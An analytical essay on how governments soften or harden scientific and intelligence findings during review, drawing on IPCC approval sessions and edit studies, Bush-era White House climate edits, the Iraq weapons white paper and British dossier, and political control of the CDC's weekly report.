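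Reporters may also misread an edit. Fox News described a major reduction in the forecast for flooding, from "hundreds of millions" of potential victims to "many millions". In the texts that DeSmogBlog printed, the draft figure was for people vulnerable to flooding and the approved figure was for additional people whom floods would reach every year by the 2080s, so both could be true.

The best-known episodes are atypical, since routine approvals attract less attention. In Brussels, for example, the passage on small islands went through without major debate and the one on Australia and New Zealand without much discussion. Hughes found that most interventions change a word or the order of sentences, and that some make the text clearer. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022, says that most government comments improve clarity.

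Even a complete list of speakers would not identify everyone with an interest in a change. Hughes points out that other countries with large stakes in fossil fuels can stay silent and let Saudi Arabia raise the objections and face the resentment they cause.

### The authors' defence

Several scientists who took part in these sessions still defend them. Chris Field, a lead author of the chapter on North America, told DeSmogBlog that authors faced three kinds of pressure in Brussels. American officials insisted on clear support for every point, which Field thought appropriate even when it meant losing a strong statement. China and Saudi Arabia tried to edit the authors' best estimates of likelihood, which Field called "inappropriate and unjustified". There was also general pressure to make statements as hard-hitting as possible. Field nevertheless judged that "the final report is true to the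 underlying science" and knew of no case in which these countries had managed to insert anything new. His account agrees with what observers saw, which was that authors had strong power to block false additions but little power to prevent deletions.

Martin Parry, who chaired most of the Brussels session, denied that the result was watered down but admitted to the Associated Press that "certain messages were lost". He thought the loss worthwhile because governments had endorsed the rest. Yvo de Boer, then the UN's top climate official, said that some countries would not have accepted the scientists' original wording, but that with the changes, "in exchange the countries are bound to this".

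John Houghton, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on physical science, went further and wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed an SPM "for political or ideological reasons" (quoted in De Pryck). This is hard to reconcile with the Brussels compromise, which did not address any scientific objection and left out a judgement that the authors kept restating until the end.

De Boer's claim that approval binds governments was directly tested at least once, in 2018. The United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. Approval did not stop these governments from distancing themselves from the report. However, campaigners cite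 the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where it presumably helps that governments accepted every sentence.

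## Comparisons of IPCC drafts with the approved text

Researchers who have both the draft and the approved text of an IPCC summary can count every change, including the routine ones that accounts of approval sessions leave out.

The comparison works best with three versions of the summary: the review draft that governments comment on, the authors' revision of it, and the approved text. The authors make the changes between the first and second versions themselves, after seeing the governments' comments, while nearly all later changes come from the approval session. A researcher who has only the first and last versions cannot tell which changes were made at which stage.

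### Growth and cuts in eight summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the review drafts and approved texts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. Excluding words in figures and tables, the average summary grew from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the 2007 assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the 2013–14 assessment.

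| Summary | Growth | Words deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 7 |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 47 |
| Mitigation, 2007 | 53% | 11 |
| Synthesis, 2007 | 31% | 17 |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 13 |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 12 |
| Mitigation, 2014 | 27% | 33 |
| Synthesis, 2014 | 35% | 9 |

The two summaries with the heaviest cuts came from the Brussels session of 2007 and the Berlin session of 2014, the two sessions that participants complained about most. They were the only summaries that ended up with fewer figures than their drafts. Political tension may have caused the cuts. Mach and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the authors had already rewritten the drafts so heavily that delegates found the text unfamiliar, which soured the sessions. Deciding between these explanations would require the middle version of each summary, which Mach and colleagues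 analysed only for the 2014 impacts summary.

Politically sensitive passages usually grew during approval. In the 2013 summary, the findings on the "hiatus", an apparent pause in warming that newspapers had covered before the session, grew from 54 words to 128. In the 2014 impacts summary, the findings on global economic losses grew from 113 words to 259. The large cuts came where governments could not agree. The section on international cooperation in the 2014 mitigation summary shrank by 66%, from 677 words to 233. Stavins, one of its authors, remembered the cut as "almost 75%".

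The 2014 synthesis lost a 156-word box on the climate treaty's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. A few months earlier, a box on the same subject had survived the session on impacts and grown from 445 words to 593. Mach and colleagues think such outcomes have much to do with how chairs manage a session. They may be right, but Field, one of the paper's four authors, co-chaired the session in which the box survived.

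An increase in word count does not show whether a finding became stronger or weaker. Softening a flat statement often adds words, such as "may" or "in some regions". The 2023 sentence on the cost of solar and wind power was slightly longer and clearly weaker after its approval session. The 74 extra words on the hiatus might explain why a short pause is poor evidence of the long-term trend, or they might give the pause more prominence. The counts are also net figures for each paragraph, so a paragraph that lost 40 words and gained 40 different ones would appear unchanged.

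### What 886 edits were for

For the 2014 impacts summary, Mach and colleagues examined each change across all three versions. They identified 886 revisions, counting two changes within a sentence separately if they had different reasons. The summary's authors had made 598 of the revisions before the session, and the other 288 were made during it. Mach and colleagues assigned each revision one or two purposes from a list of eleven.

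| Purpose | Before the session | In the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 242 (20%) | 74 (13%) |
| Scientific rigour | 220 (18%) | 55 (10%) |
| Explanation | 148 (12%) | 80 (14%) |
| Emphasis | 105 (9%) | 69 (12%) |
| Typographical adjustment | 101 (8%) | 25 (4%) |
| Comprehensiveness | 99 (8%) | 88 (15%) |
| Policy relevance | 69 (6%) | 88 (15%) |
| Degree of qualification | 55 (5%) | 34 (6%) |
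| Balance | 36 (3%) | 30 (5%) |
| Background context | 14 (1%) | 0 |
| Rules of the approval process | 0 | 4 (1%) |
| No second purpose | 107 (9%) | 29 (5%) |

Before the approval session, the authors mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates and authors more often added examples or explained what a finding meant for policy. Because these additions lengthened the text, the session accounted for about a third of the revisions but 46% of the added length.

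The category closest to softening and hardening is "degree of qualification", which covers changes to how strongly the text qualified a finding. About 10% of all revisions fell into this category, including 9% of those made before the session and 12% of those made during it. The category accounts for only 5% of purposes (89 of 1,772) because Mach and colleagues counted two purposes per revision.

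Mach and colleagues do not report how many of the 89 revisions made a finding more certain and how many made it less certain, but they published a file listing every revision, so a reader could sort them by hand. The percentages alone don't show whether approval weakens findings or leaves them intact.

Softening could also fall under other headings. An edit that moves a worrying result from the start of a paragraph to the end would presumably count as "emphasis", and one that changes "many regions" to "some regions" could count as "scientific rigour" if the chapter supports the narrower claim. A tally also gives every revision the same weight, so when governments in Brussels removed "very high confidence" from the first main finding, that counted the same as correcting a typing error.

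Three of the four coders, including Field, had edited the report whose summary they were studying. Mach assigned purposes to the changes and then checked her assignments. Freeman, who had not edited the report, queried them, and the two settled each disagreement, though the article gives no rate of agreement. The editors' experience helped, because an outsider comparing two versions of a sentence can only guess why it changed. But an editor who won over a delegation by adding a phrase has some reason to remember the phrase as a clarification.

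They also chose this summary because they knew it best. It was approved more easily than some others, with only 12 words deleted for every 100 added. The shares might be quite different for the Brussels and Berlin summaries.

Mach and colleagues found little support for the complaint that governments make summaries harder to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, four of the eight summaries became easier to read and four became harder. Most also gained connecting words that show how one point relates to the next, so some of the added text was ordinary good editing.

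### Which governments ask for changes

Written comments show who wanted a change, which a comparison of two texts cannot. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025), a working paper, studied all 4,954 comments that 42 governments and the European Union submitted on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, or about 115 for each of its 43 pages. After this review, the IPCC authors' revisions lengthened the draft by 28%, from 17,359 words to 22,212. The 2014 impacts summary had grown by 13% at the same stage, though the two teams may have counted words differently.

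Bayer and Crippa divided the draft into 40 parts and counted each government's comments on each part. They tested whether governments with more at stake commented more, measuring stake mainly by oil wealth per person. In their simplest model, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil wealth was associated with 1.24 more comments per part, compared with an average of about four. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 2.15, so the link is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The link remained after they controlled for national income, emissions, scientific strength and delegation size.

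The results are less reliable for the countries with the most oil. The simplest model predicts almost 13 comments per part from Saudi Arabia, with an interval from about 6 to 29. In a later dataset, which leaves out some kinds of comment, the same researchers counted 202 comments from Saudi Arabia, or about five per part, and 540 from the United States. The sample contains only governments that submitted comments, so it cannot explain why most of the IPCC's 195 members submitted none.

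In their second test, Bayer and Crippa examined which passages governments commented on. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on passages about capturing and storing carbon dioxide, which would let factories keep running. Countries with large farm sectors were more likely to comment on passages about agriculture and land. A typical increase in the size of either sector raised the chance of a comment on the relevant passage by about 40 percentage points. Heavy beef consumption raised the chance of a comment on the land passages by about 15 points.

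Governments with opposite worries can comment on the same sentence. One draft sentence recommended carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning emissions left over after industry had made other cuts. Norway, an oil producer, asked to delete those words, which would have removed the limit on when to use the technology. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for at least a footnote on the technology's drawbacks. Both requests were in line with the governments' interests, and Saint Lucia's would also have given readers a useful caveat. Bayer and Crippa write that such comments need not be ill-intentioned.

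### Which governments get them

Bayer and Crippa measured attempts to change the text. Their second paper on the same draft, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), measures how often such attempts succeeded. Assistants compared the draft with the marked-up revision by the report's authors and judged whether each of about 3,600 comments had led to a change. The report's authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

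Some of the changes the authors made were plain improvements. The United States asked why solar panels had a smaller share of the electricity market than wind turbines when the installed capacity of each was about the same, and the authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity for the same capacity. They made no changes in response to some comments that look more political. Argentina wanted "low carbon options" in place of "plant-based diets", and Saudi Arabia objected that a projection of warming under current policies was "policy prescriptive". Either government could raise the matter again in the session.

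The 31% figure probably overstates governments' influence. The assistants counted any change that addressed a comment "in language or in spirit", however small. If five governments asked for the same correction, one edit would count as five successes. The figure also doesn't distinguish changes that weakened a statement from changes that strengthened it. For example, India successfully asked for the word "potential" to be deleted, which can make a statement firmer.

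Crippa and Bayer's main finding is that authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. For each additional percentage point of academics from a government's own country on the team responsible for a passage, the chance that the team accepted that government's comment rose by about 0.7 percentage points. British academics made up 12% of the team responsible for a paragraph on energy demand, which in the model is associated with a rise of about nine percentage points for British comments. The comparison accounts for some countries writing better comments in general and for some passages being easier to change. It does not fully account for governments commenting especially well on subjects in which their own scientists are strong, which would often be the subjects those scientists were writing about.

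Crippa and Bayer attribute the pattern to career incentives. Academics may hope for government appointments, or for research money in fields that an IPCC report has made prominent. Crippa and Bayer think direct pressure is unlikely, because authors employed by ministries and other bodies outside research showed no clear favouritism. But the estimate for those authors is only slightly smaller than the one for academics and much less precise, so it is compatible with either no favouritism or as much as the academics showed.

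### When governments agree to weaken a finding

Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used new data on which governments supported or opposed draft statements in the approval sessions for the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. Hai's statistical model places governments that usually took the same side close together on a line. The main division was among large polluters, with long-industrialised countries such as the United States and Britain at one end and newer industrial powers such as China and India at the other. Disputes between large polluters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change were less common.

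When a finding was well established, the large polluters argued about which of them it made look responsible, but they agreed with each other more often when the science was uncertain. Hai's explanation is that they all benefit from a weaker case for cutting emissions, and uncertain findings leave room to weaken it. Hai calls this result only suggestive. If it is right, observers who look for disputes will miss some of the weakening, because governments that all want a weaker sentence have little to argue about.

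Hai also traces how one wording change was later used politically. Drafts for the sixth assessment referred to phasing out fossil fuels. China proposed narrower language about "unabated coal power" and inefficient subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the reference to a phase-out. The approved mitigation summary uses "phase-out" once, about "emissions-intensive facilities". At the UN climate conference in December 2023, its Emirati president said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out of fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C. A spokesperson later said the Emirates were "quoting the science". Governments had helped to remove the phrase, and one of them could then cite its absence as a scientific finding.

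### Counting words for uncertainty

Counting the IPCC's calibrated terms is a simpler way to look for softening. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 such terms in the 2013 report on physical science, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. It ranked the confidence terms from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high") and the likelihood terms from 1 ("about as likely as not") to 6 ("virtually certain" or its opposite, "exceptionally unlikely").

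Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence and likelihood scores between the summary that governments approved line by line and the chapters, which they only accepted. If approval made findings sound less certain, one might expect the summary to score lower. The approved summary averaged 3.3 for confidence and 3.5 for likelihood, and the averages for the chapters, their executive summaries and the Technical Summary all lay between 3.1 and 3.5. In the approved summary, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower.

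This is only weak evidence against a general softening during approval, because authors select a small part of the chapters for the summary. If they tend to choose the more certain findings, and governments then lower the confidence of some, the averages could still match. A better test would follow each term from the review draft to the approved text and record whether it went up, went down or disappeared.

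This method is especially unreliable when calibrated terms are deleted. The IPCC lets authors state findings backed by overwhelming evidence as plain fact, without a calibrated term, and the count excludes those findings. Only 10 of the 19 boxed headline statements in the 2013 summary contain a calibrated term, so the averages leave out some of the firmest conclusions. The Brussels deletion would appear in such a count as a small drop in average certainty, even though it made the finding sound firmer to most readers.

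Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe the language of the whole report as "remarkably conservative" and offer three reasons. The IPCC's guidance asks authors to report unlikely but serious outcomes, which produces many terms at the low end. The climate is complicated, so one well-measured effect may have several uncertain causes. The third reason is "seepage", in which scientists become more cautious because they expect opponents of climate science to attack any mistake. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think seepage may be the most important of the three, but they cannot show this by counting terms. One would expect a middling average from honest authors working on hard questions such as future hurricanes and regional rainfall, and it doesn't conflict with near-unanimous agreement that people are warming the planet.

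If seepage does occur, authors would soften both the chapters and the summary before any government saw them. Comparing the two would not reveal this softening.

### Edits made in expectation of an objection

Two thirds of the revisions to the 2014 impacts summary came between governments' written comments and the approval session, so some may have been made in anticipation of what governments would say at the session.

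Accounts from IPCC authors suggest that the prospect of government objections can affect how they draft, though not how often. Crippa and Bayer surveyed 225 people who had written for the IPCC's fifth or sixth assessment, 19% of those they invited. One wrote that authors "might fear retaliation". Another said that teams take care over rejected comments because "some governments push back harder than others". Others insisted that they judged comments on their merits. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, an article that draws on the experience of a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that authors may respond to critical comments by avoiding clear statements.

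Comparing the texts can't show whether authors made an edit in anticipation of political objections, because such an edit can look identical to an ordinary correction. Suppose authors change "high confidence" to "medium confidence" a week before an approval session. A reviewer may have pointed out a study the authors had missed. The authors may have expected Saudi Arabia to fight the sentence and decided to save time. Or a hostile comment may have led them to recheck the evidence and find a real weakness, in which case the edit is both anticipatory and correct. In all three cases, a coder comparing the two versions would see the same one-word change, and the authors would probably give "scientific rigour" as the reason.

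The review draft is also an imperfect baseline for these comparisons, because its authors have already seen governments' comments on the chapters. Crippa and Bayer treat the draft as an approximation of what the science alone would support, and acknowledge that this is an assumption. The comparisons therefore miss anything the authors softened before that draft.

If other records showed that authors lowered a confidence level more often when a government asked than when an outside expert with an equally good argument did, the government's power over approval would be a plausible reason. But it is hard to judge fairly which arguments are equally good. If authors feared objections, they should also accept an unusually high share of the written comments from the most obstructive governments. Crippa and Bayer did not test for this. They found that authors favoured their home governments, which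 are not necessarily the ones that obstruct sessions.

In an experiment within their survey, Crippa and Bayer showed authors six invented draft statements, each with an invented comment from a named government, and asked whether they would change the text. The experiment was designed to test whether authors favoured their own governments. It found no sign of this among academics, though the sample was too small to rule it out. Most of the comments asked for softer wording, so the results also bear on how authors respond to such requests. One comment proposed "medium-to-high confidence" instead of "high confidence", and another asked for a reminder that the causes of some climate impacts are hard to establish. When the comment came from a foreign government, authors agreed to make a change about 54% of the time, even though no approval session was coming and no government could punish a refusal.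 Some may have answered out of habits formed in real reviews, but many probably thought the milder wording was reasonable.

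## Clearance inside governments: edits found by inquiries and surveys of scientists

When a single government clears a report, no outside observer takes notes, and the drafts normally stay unpublished. They tend to come out only when a legislature or special inquiry demands them after a public dispute. In the United States, such demands have yielded drafts of climate reports and of an assessment of Iraq's weapons, as well as emails about a public health journal. These documents often show who changed a sentence, which cannot be learned by comparing IPCC drafts.

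### White House edits to climate reports

In July 2006 the House Oversight Committee asked the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) for documents about its edits to government climate reports. CEQ resisted but eventually handed over about 27,000 pages. Democrats took control of the House before the committee finished, and the new majority set out its findings in *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007).

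Most of the edits came from Philip Cooney, CEQ's chief of staff. He was a lawyer who had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, and had led its climate team. In 2002 and 2003, he and Bryan Hannegan, a climate scientist at CEQ, edited four drafts of the government's Strategic Plan for climate research. The majority counted at least 181 edits that exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty and at least 113 that played down the human role in warming.

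| Scientists' draft | After CEQ's edit |
|---|---|
| Warming "will also affect Arctic land areas" | It "may also affect" them |
| Recent warming "has been linked to" changes such as coral bleaching | It "has been indicated as potentially linked to" them |
| Models "have demonstrated" that the changes of the past century "are consistent with" a significant human contribution | Models "have indicated" that the changes "are likely consistent with" one |
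| Abrupt changes with "potentially severe impacts" | "Potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts" |

All four edits soften the text. The third is hard to defend even as caution, because modellers can check whether their simulations are consistent with the observed warming, and there is no obvious reason for the doubt that "likely" adds.

The figure of 294 counts edits that CEQ proposed, and the majority says only that "dozens" of each kind reached the published plan. The majority also gave no count of edits that left a finding's certainty unchanged or increased it, so readers can't tell from its report what share of CEQ's edits added doubt.

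A better measure of CEQ's influence comes from *Our Changing Planet*, an annual report to Congress on climate research. In November 2002 James Mahoney, the meteorologist who directed the government's climate science programme, and a colleague, Richard Moss, told Cooney that they had accepted about 80% of CEQ's roughly 110 proposed revisions. The IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary incorporated 31% of governments' written comments. The two processes were very different, but the gap would be consistent with scientists finding it harder to refuse their own White House than a foreign ministry.

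Mahoney and Moss objected to some of the remaining edits. According to the scientists' draft, better models could yield findings "essential to projecting" how climate change would affect ecosystems. In Cooney's version, the models could "in the long run provide information on the potential impacts". Mahoney and Moss replied that research was already providing such information, but "in the long run" stayed in the published report. They also warned that deleting a paragraph on research needs would make the summary "less accurate and less balanced", but the paragraph does not appear in the final version.

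A dispute over edits at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended with the agency withholding material. Cooney wrote on one set of edits, "These changes must be made." He deleted a statement from the agency's draft *Report on the Environment* that climate change has global consequences for health and the environment. He replaced a quotation about greenhouse gases causing temperatures to rise, which came from the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science. His replacement said that some activities emit gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation. He also added a reference to a paper, partly funded by his former employer, that disputed whether the twentieth century had been unusually warm. In a memo to the vice president's office, he called the paper an opening to "potentially invigorate debate".

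EPA staff gave the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, three options, and she chose to drop the climate section. The other two were to accept the edits and take "severe criticism" from scientists, or to keep negotiating and risk antagonising the White House.

Political appointees at the Department of Commerce, which now clears US evaluations of AI models, edited climate findings too. In 2006 Thomas Karl, who ran the government's climate data centre, was preparing testimony for the committee. One official changed a statement that global warming "is playing some role" in increased hurricane activity to say that it "may play" some role. Another added a warning that "a specific cause and effect relationship cannot be assumed" to a slide showing carbon dioxide and temperature rising together. The warning was correct about that chart, since correlation alone does not establish a cause. But the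 case for human-caused warming also rested on other evidence, so the warning left listeners with less confidence than the evidence justified.

### The dissenting members' reply

In the House Oversight Committee's *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007), Republican members responded mainly that Mahoney, a scientist, had the final say over the climate programme's reports and had rejected or modified some edits. CEQ was also one of many offices that commented, and the form on which Cooney approved the Strategic Plan had no box for refusing. Cooney testified that the plan would probably have been published without his approval.

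The majority gave too little weight to Mahoney's formal authority, but that authority does not settle who had the power in practice. Mahoney objected in writing to the *Our Changing Planet* edits, and the published text still followed CEQ on at least two of them. In the EPA case, Cooney denied that "These changes must be made" was an order, but he also testified that the agency had to engage with his comments if it wanted to publish. Whitman, like Mahoney, was free to decide, and she chose to publish nothing on the subject.

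The minority also defended particular edits. It argued that "may" was more accurate than "will" for the Arctic because nobody had proved any future impact of climate change. By that standard, every forecast would need a "may", even one that is 99% certain. "Very likely" would have met the objection while still conveying a high probability. The minority had a stronger argument about the word "potential", which the majority had treated as a sign of added doubt, because Mahoney and Moss had used it themselves in their reply to Cooney.

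Its best criticism was that the majority had not asked independent scientists to review each edit, and had relied on Rick Piltz, a former official who was not a scientist, for its overall description. Some edits may well have corrected overstatements. Cooney said he had followed a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which described the science of climate and health as "in its infancy". The majority replied that he had used that report's uncertainties but deleted its findings, and the EPA draft confirms this.

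AIP's *Democrats, Republicans Spar over Administration Climate Science Policy* (2007) records that the committee adopted the majority report on a party-line vote. The majority concluded that the administration had made a "systematic effort to manipulate climate change science", while the minority concluded that officials had been making policy, which was their job. The drafts and memos show that CEQ pressed for several reports to express more doubt and often succeeded. They are weaker evidence of why it did so, although Cooney's memo on the industry-funded paper is hard to reconcile with neutral editing.

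### Iraq's weapons: the American white paper

In the autumn of 2002, American and British officials made the opposite kind of change, removing doubt from a judgement of risk. On 1 October, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published a white paper with nearly the same key judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two texts.

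| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge that Iraq has" some | "Iraq has" some |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for nuclear weapons | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
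| Drones | Probably for biological attack, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological attack |
| Targets of a biological attack | None named in this judgement | "Potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Nearly all of these changes are hardenings. The figure for the chemical stockpile is also a coarsening, because "a few hundred" omits both ends of the range. One edit softened a claim. In the classified estimate, the agencies assessed that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. The white paper's drafters dropped "we assess" but put "probably" before the list of chemicals.

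According to the documents, the removal of "we judge" and "we assess" came from an instruction by the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia. He had told the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had yet decided whether the paper would be issued in the name of the intelligence agencies or of the whole government. He described this as a matter of style and thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. His explanation is plausible, but it does not excuse the loss of expressed doubt. Officials had almost entirely avoided "we" in a similar white paper in 1998 and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

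Officials also said they had not named the agencies that disagreed for security reasons, because Iraq could use an American agency's view that the aluminium tubes were for rockets as a cover story. But the white paper did say that some specialists held this view. It left out only that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, whose staff were the government's nuclear experts.

The word "most" was misleading even in the classified version. Of the four agencies that analysed intelligence from all sources, two thought the tubes were for nuclear weapons and two thought they probably were not. The estimate reached "most agencies" by also counting two that collect intelligence but do not analyse it in this way. Several analysts also told the committee that the estimate's summary was more certain than its body, so some caveats had been lost before anyone adapted the text for the public.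 The summary stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", where CIA analysts would have preferred "we assess" or "we judge".

The committee concluded that removing the caveats from the white paper had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It also found no evidence that administration officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The committee approved the findings unanimously, according to *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004), published by Ron Wyden's office. The climate committee, by contrast, voted along party lines.

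### What the senators counted as pressure

The finding on pressure rests mainly on interviews. The committee's staff spoke to more than 200 people, and many analysts denied feeling any pressure over Iraq's weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, and those present described the visits as fact-finding. The analysts' denials deserve weight, but an analyst who had given in to pressure would have had a professional reason not to admit it.

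The answer also depends on what counts as "pressure". Richard Kerr, who led an internal review of the intelligence, said some people had complained informally that officials kept asking the same questions. Kerr thought this was normal, and his team concluded that nobody had changed a judgement because of it. The team would not name those who had complained, so the committee's staff could not question them.

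The committee did find officials objecting to particular words on other subjects. A State Department analyst who was asked to clear a speech on Cuba proposed, among other changes, replacing the word "program" in a reference to biological weapons with less definite language. The under secretary who was to give the speech berated the analyst and later asked for the analyst's removal from the job. The analyst kept the job, and the agencies eventually cleared the phrase "research and development effort". In another case, a Pentagon official told an intelligence analyst not to say that Israel had "assassinated" terrorist leaders. The analyst produced Hebrew newspaper articles that used the word, but never used it in a briefing again. The analyst's own account is the only evidence of this anticipatory editing.

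The White House refused to give the 2004 inquiry the president's daily intelligence briefs, and the committee postponed its study of what politicians had said in public. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker in the Senate later said the study had found that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent. This is consistent with the finding on pressure, because politicians can overstate an assessment without asking anyone to change it.

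The historian John Prados is more critical of the white paper itself. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, he points out that a July 2002 draft predates the classified estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. The Senate committee had found that work on the paper began in May, after a meeting at the White House. The early start supports the view that the government wanted a public case before the agencies had agreed on their assessment. It does not show that anyone told analysts what to conclude, and the key judgements in the final version did come from the estimate.

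### Britain's dossier

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. Officials of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, took charge of the text. Lord Butler's official inquiry into the intelligence reported in 2004 and printed extracts from the dossier beside the secret assessments it was based on.

In March 2002 the intelligence committee told ministers that its information on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. The public dossier said that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gave "a fuller picture" of Iraq's plans, and that the need to protect sources limited the detail the government could publish.

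The Butler inquiry found that this may have led readers to imagine "fuller and firmer intelligence" behind the judgements than existed (PBS, 2004). It also criticised Prime Minister Tony Blair for calling the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative". A government that publishes an AI evaluation without the attack methods could create the same impression, since readers may assume that the withheld part contains the proof.

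One of the dossier's best-known claims was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler found the claim unclear and concluded that it should not have appeared in that form.

Butler's conclusion about political pressure resembled the senators'. His inquiry found no evidence of deliberate distortion, or that government departments' policy aims had biased the secret assessments. But it found that writing a public document to support government policy had strained the committee's neutrality. Blair told Parliament that Butler had confirmed the government's good faith and had also found that the dossier should have had "more caveats attached to it" (Hansard, 2004). Both statements were accurate. An official who checked the dossier only for bad faith would have approved it despite the missing caveats.

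*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of a later British inquiry's report, records a witness's evidence that, since the Butler review, the front page of the committee's assessments has included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Readers now see these caveats on the same page as the main judgements.

### The CDC's weekly report

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, use its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* to report outbreaks and other findings quickly. The CDC has published the journal since 1952, and for decades it told outsiders only the titles of forthcoming papers. This was an unwritten tradition, according to *CARES Act* (2023), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

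In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC began sharing summaries and full drafts of forthcoming papers with officials elsewhere in government, including political appointees. It described the change as part of a "whole-of-government" response. From then until the end of the year, an appointee outside the agency asked for edits to the papers.

Congressional investigators later found that appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, had altered or delayed five reports and tried to control several others. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration's Halt of CDC's Weekly Scientific Report Stalls Bird Flu Studies* describes one of the five, a July 2020 paper on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia. Paul Alexander, a scientific adviser at the department, complained to the journal's editors that the paper read "as if to send a message of NOT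 to re-open". The published version kept the draft's data but omitted its remarks on what the outbreak meant for schools. Alexander later described the paper to the department's spokesman as a "small victory".

Michael Iademarco, who oversaw the journal at the time, denies that the appointees had any success. He told NPR's *Unease grows at the CDC as Trump administration keeps grip on research* that "we never did anything to change the science or the communication". The two accounts agree about the data but conflict over communication, unless the editors had their own reasons for cutting the remarks about schools. Both men had something to gain, since Alexander was boasting to a colleague and Iademarco was defending a journal he had overseen. In any case, removing the remarks softened the paper, because a school official would have had to work out the implications alone.

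In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, appointees went from editing papers to deciding whether they were published. The acting health secretary, Dorothy Fink, ordered federal health agencies not to publish anything until a presidential appointee had "reviewed and approved" it. The CDC's Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report missed an issue for the first time in its history. A CDC spokesperson said the pause would be short and would let the new team set up a review process.

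When the pause began to lift, the administration still held back three finished studies of bird flu, officials told CBS News (*Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*). The studies covered infected pet cats, wastewater testing, and whether cattle vets had caught the virus without knowing it. The administration instead ordered research on the health effects of wildfires, days after Trump had criticised California's governor over fires there, and staff scrambled to find suitable papers. NPR later reported that the CDC journal had published a bird flu study but other work on the outbreak remained delayed.

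The delay also affected about 150 vets who had answered questions and given blood for one of the studies. Their professional association had to cancel a meeting at which it planned to tell them the results.

The evidence for 2025 is weaker than for 2020, because it comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously, and no inquiry has published their superiors' emails. There may also be fewer emails to find. Staff told NPR that they received most instructions about permitted topics orally, often by telephone. By contrast, Philip Cooney's edits became public because he wrote them on the drafts.

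### What counts as interference

GAO defines political interference as influence that "seeks to undermine" an agency's impartiality, nonpartisanship or professional judgement, so whether an edit counts depends on its intent. A failed attempt to change a CDC paper would count, but removing "we judge" from the Iraq white paper for reasons of style would not, even though the removal misled the public.

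In May 2023, GAO asked 11 experts how health agencies could protect themselves from political interference. The experts thought a politician could properly ask an agency to speed up or prioritize a project, but not distort the science behind a decision. The 2025 order for wildfire papers is close to that line. Asking for research on a current disaster is a normal use of political authority, but withholding finished work on an outbreak at the same time is much harder to defend as setting priorities.

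To prompt discussion, GAO gave the experts six disputed episodes, three from the Trump administration and three from the Biden administration. It did not ask them to decide whether any was interference. In one Biden-era episode, the CDC's 2021 guidance on reopening schools included wording suggested by a teachers' union. The manager of the agency's Covid-19 response called this "uncommon". The CDC's director replied that the agency had consulted more than 50 groups.

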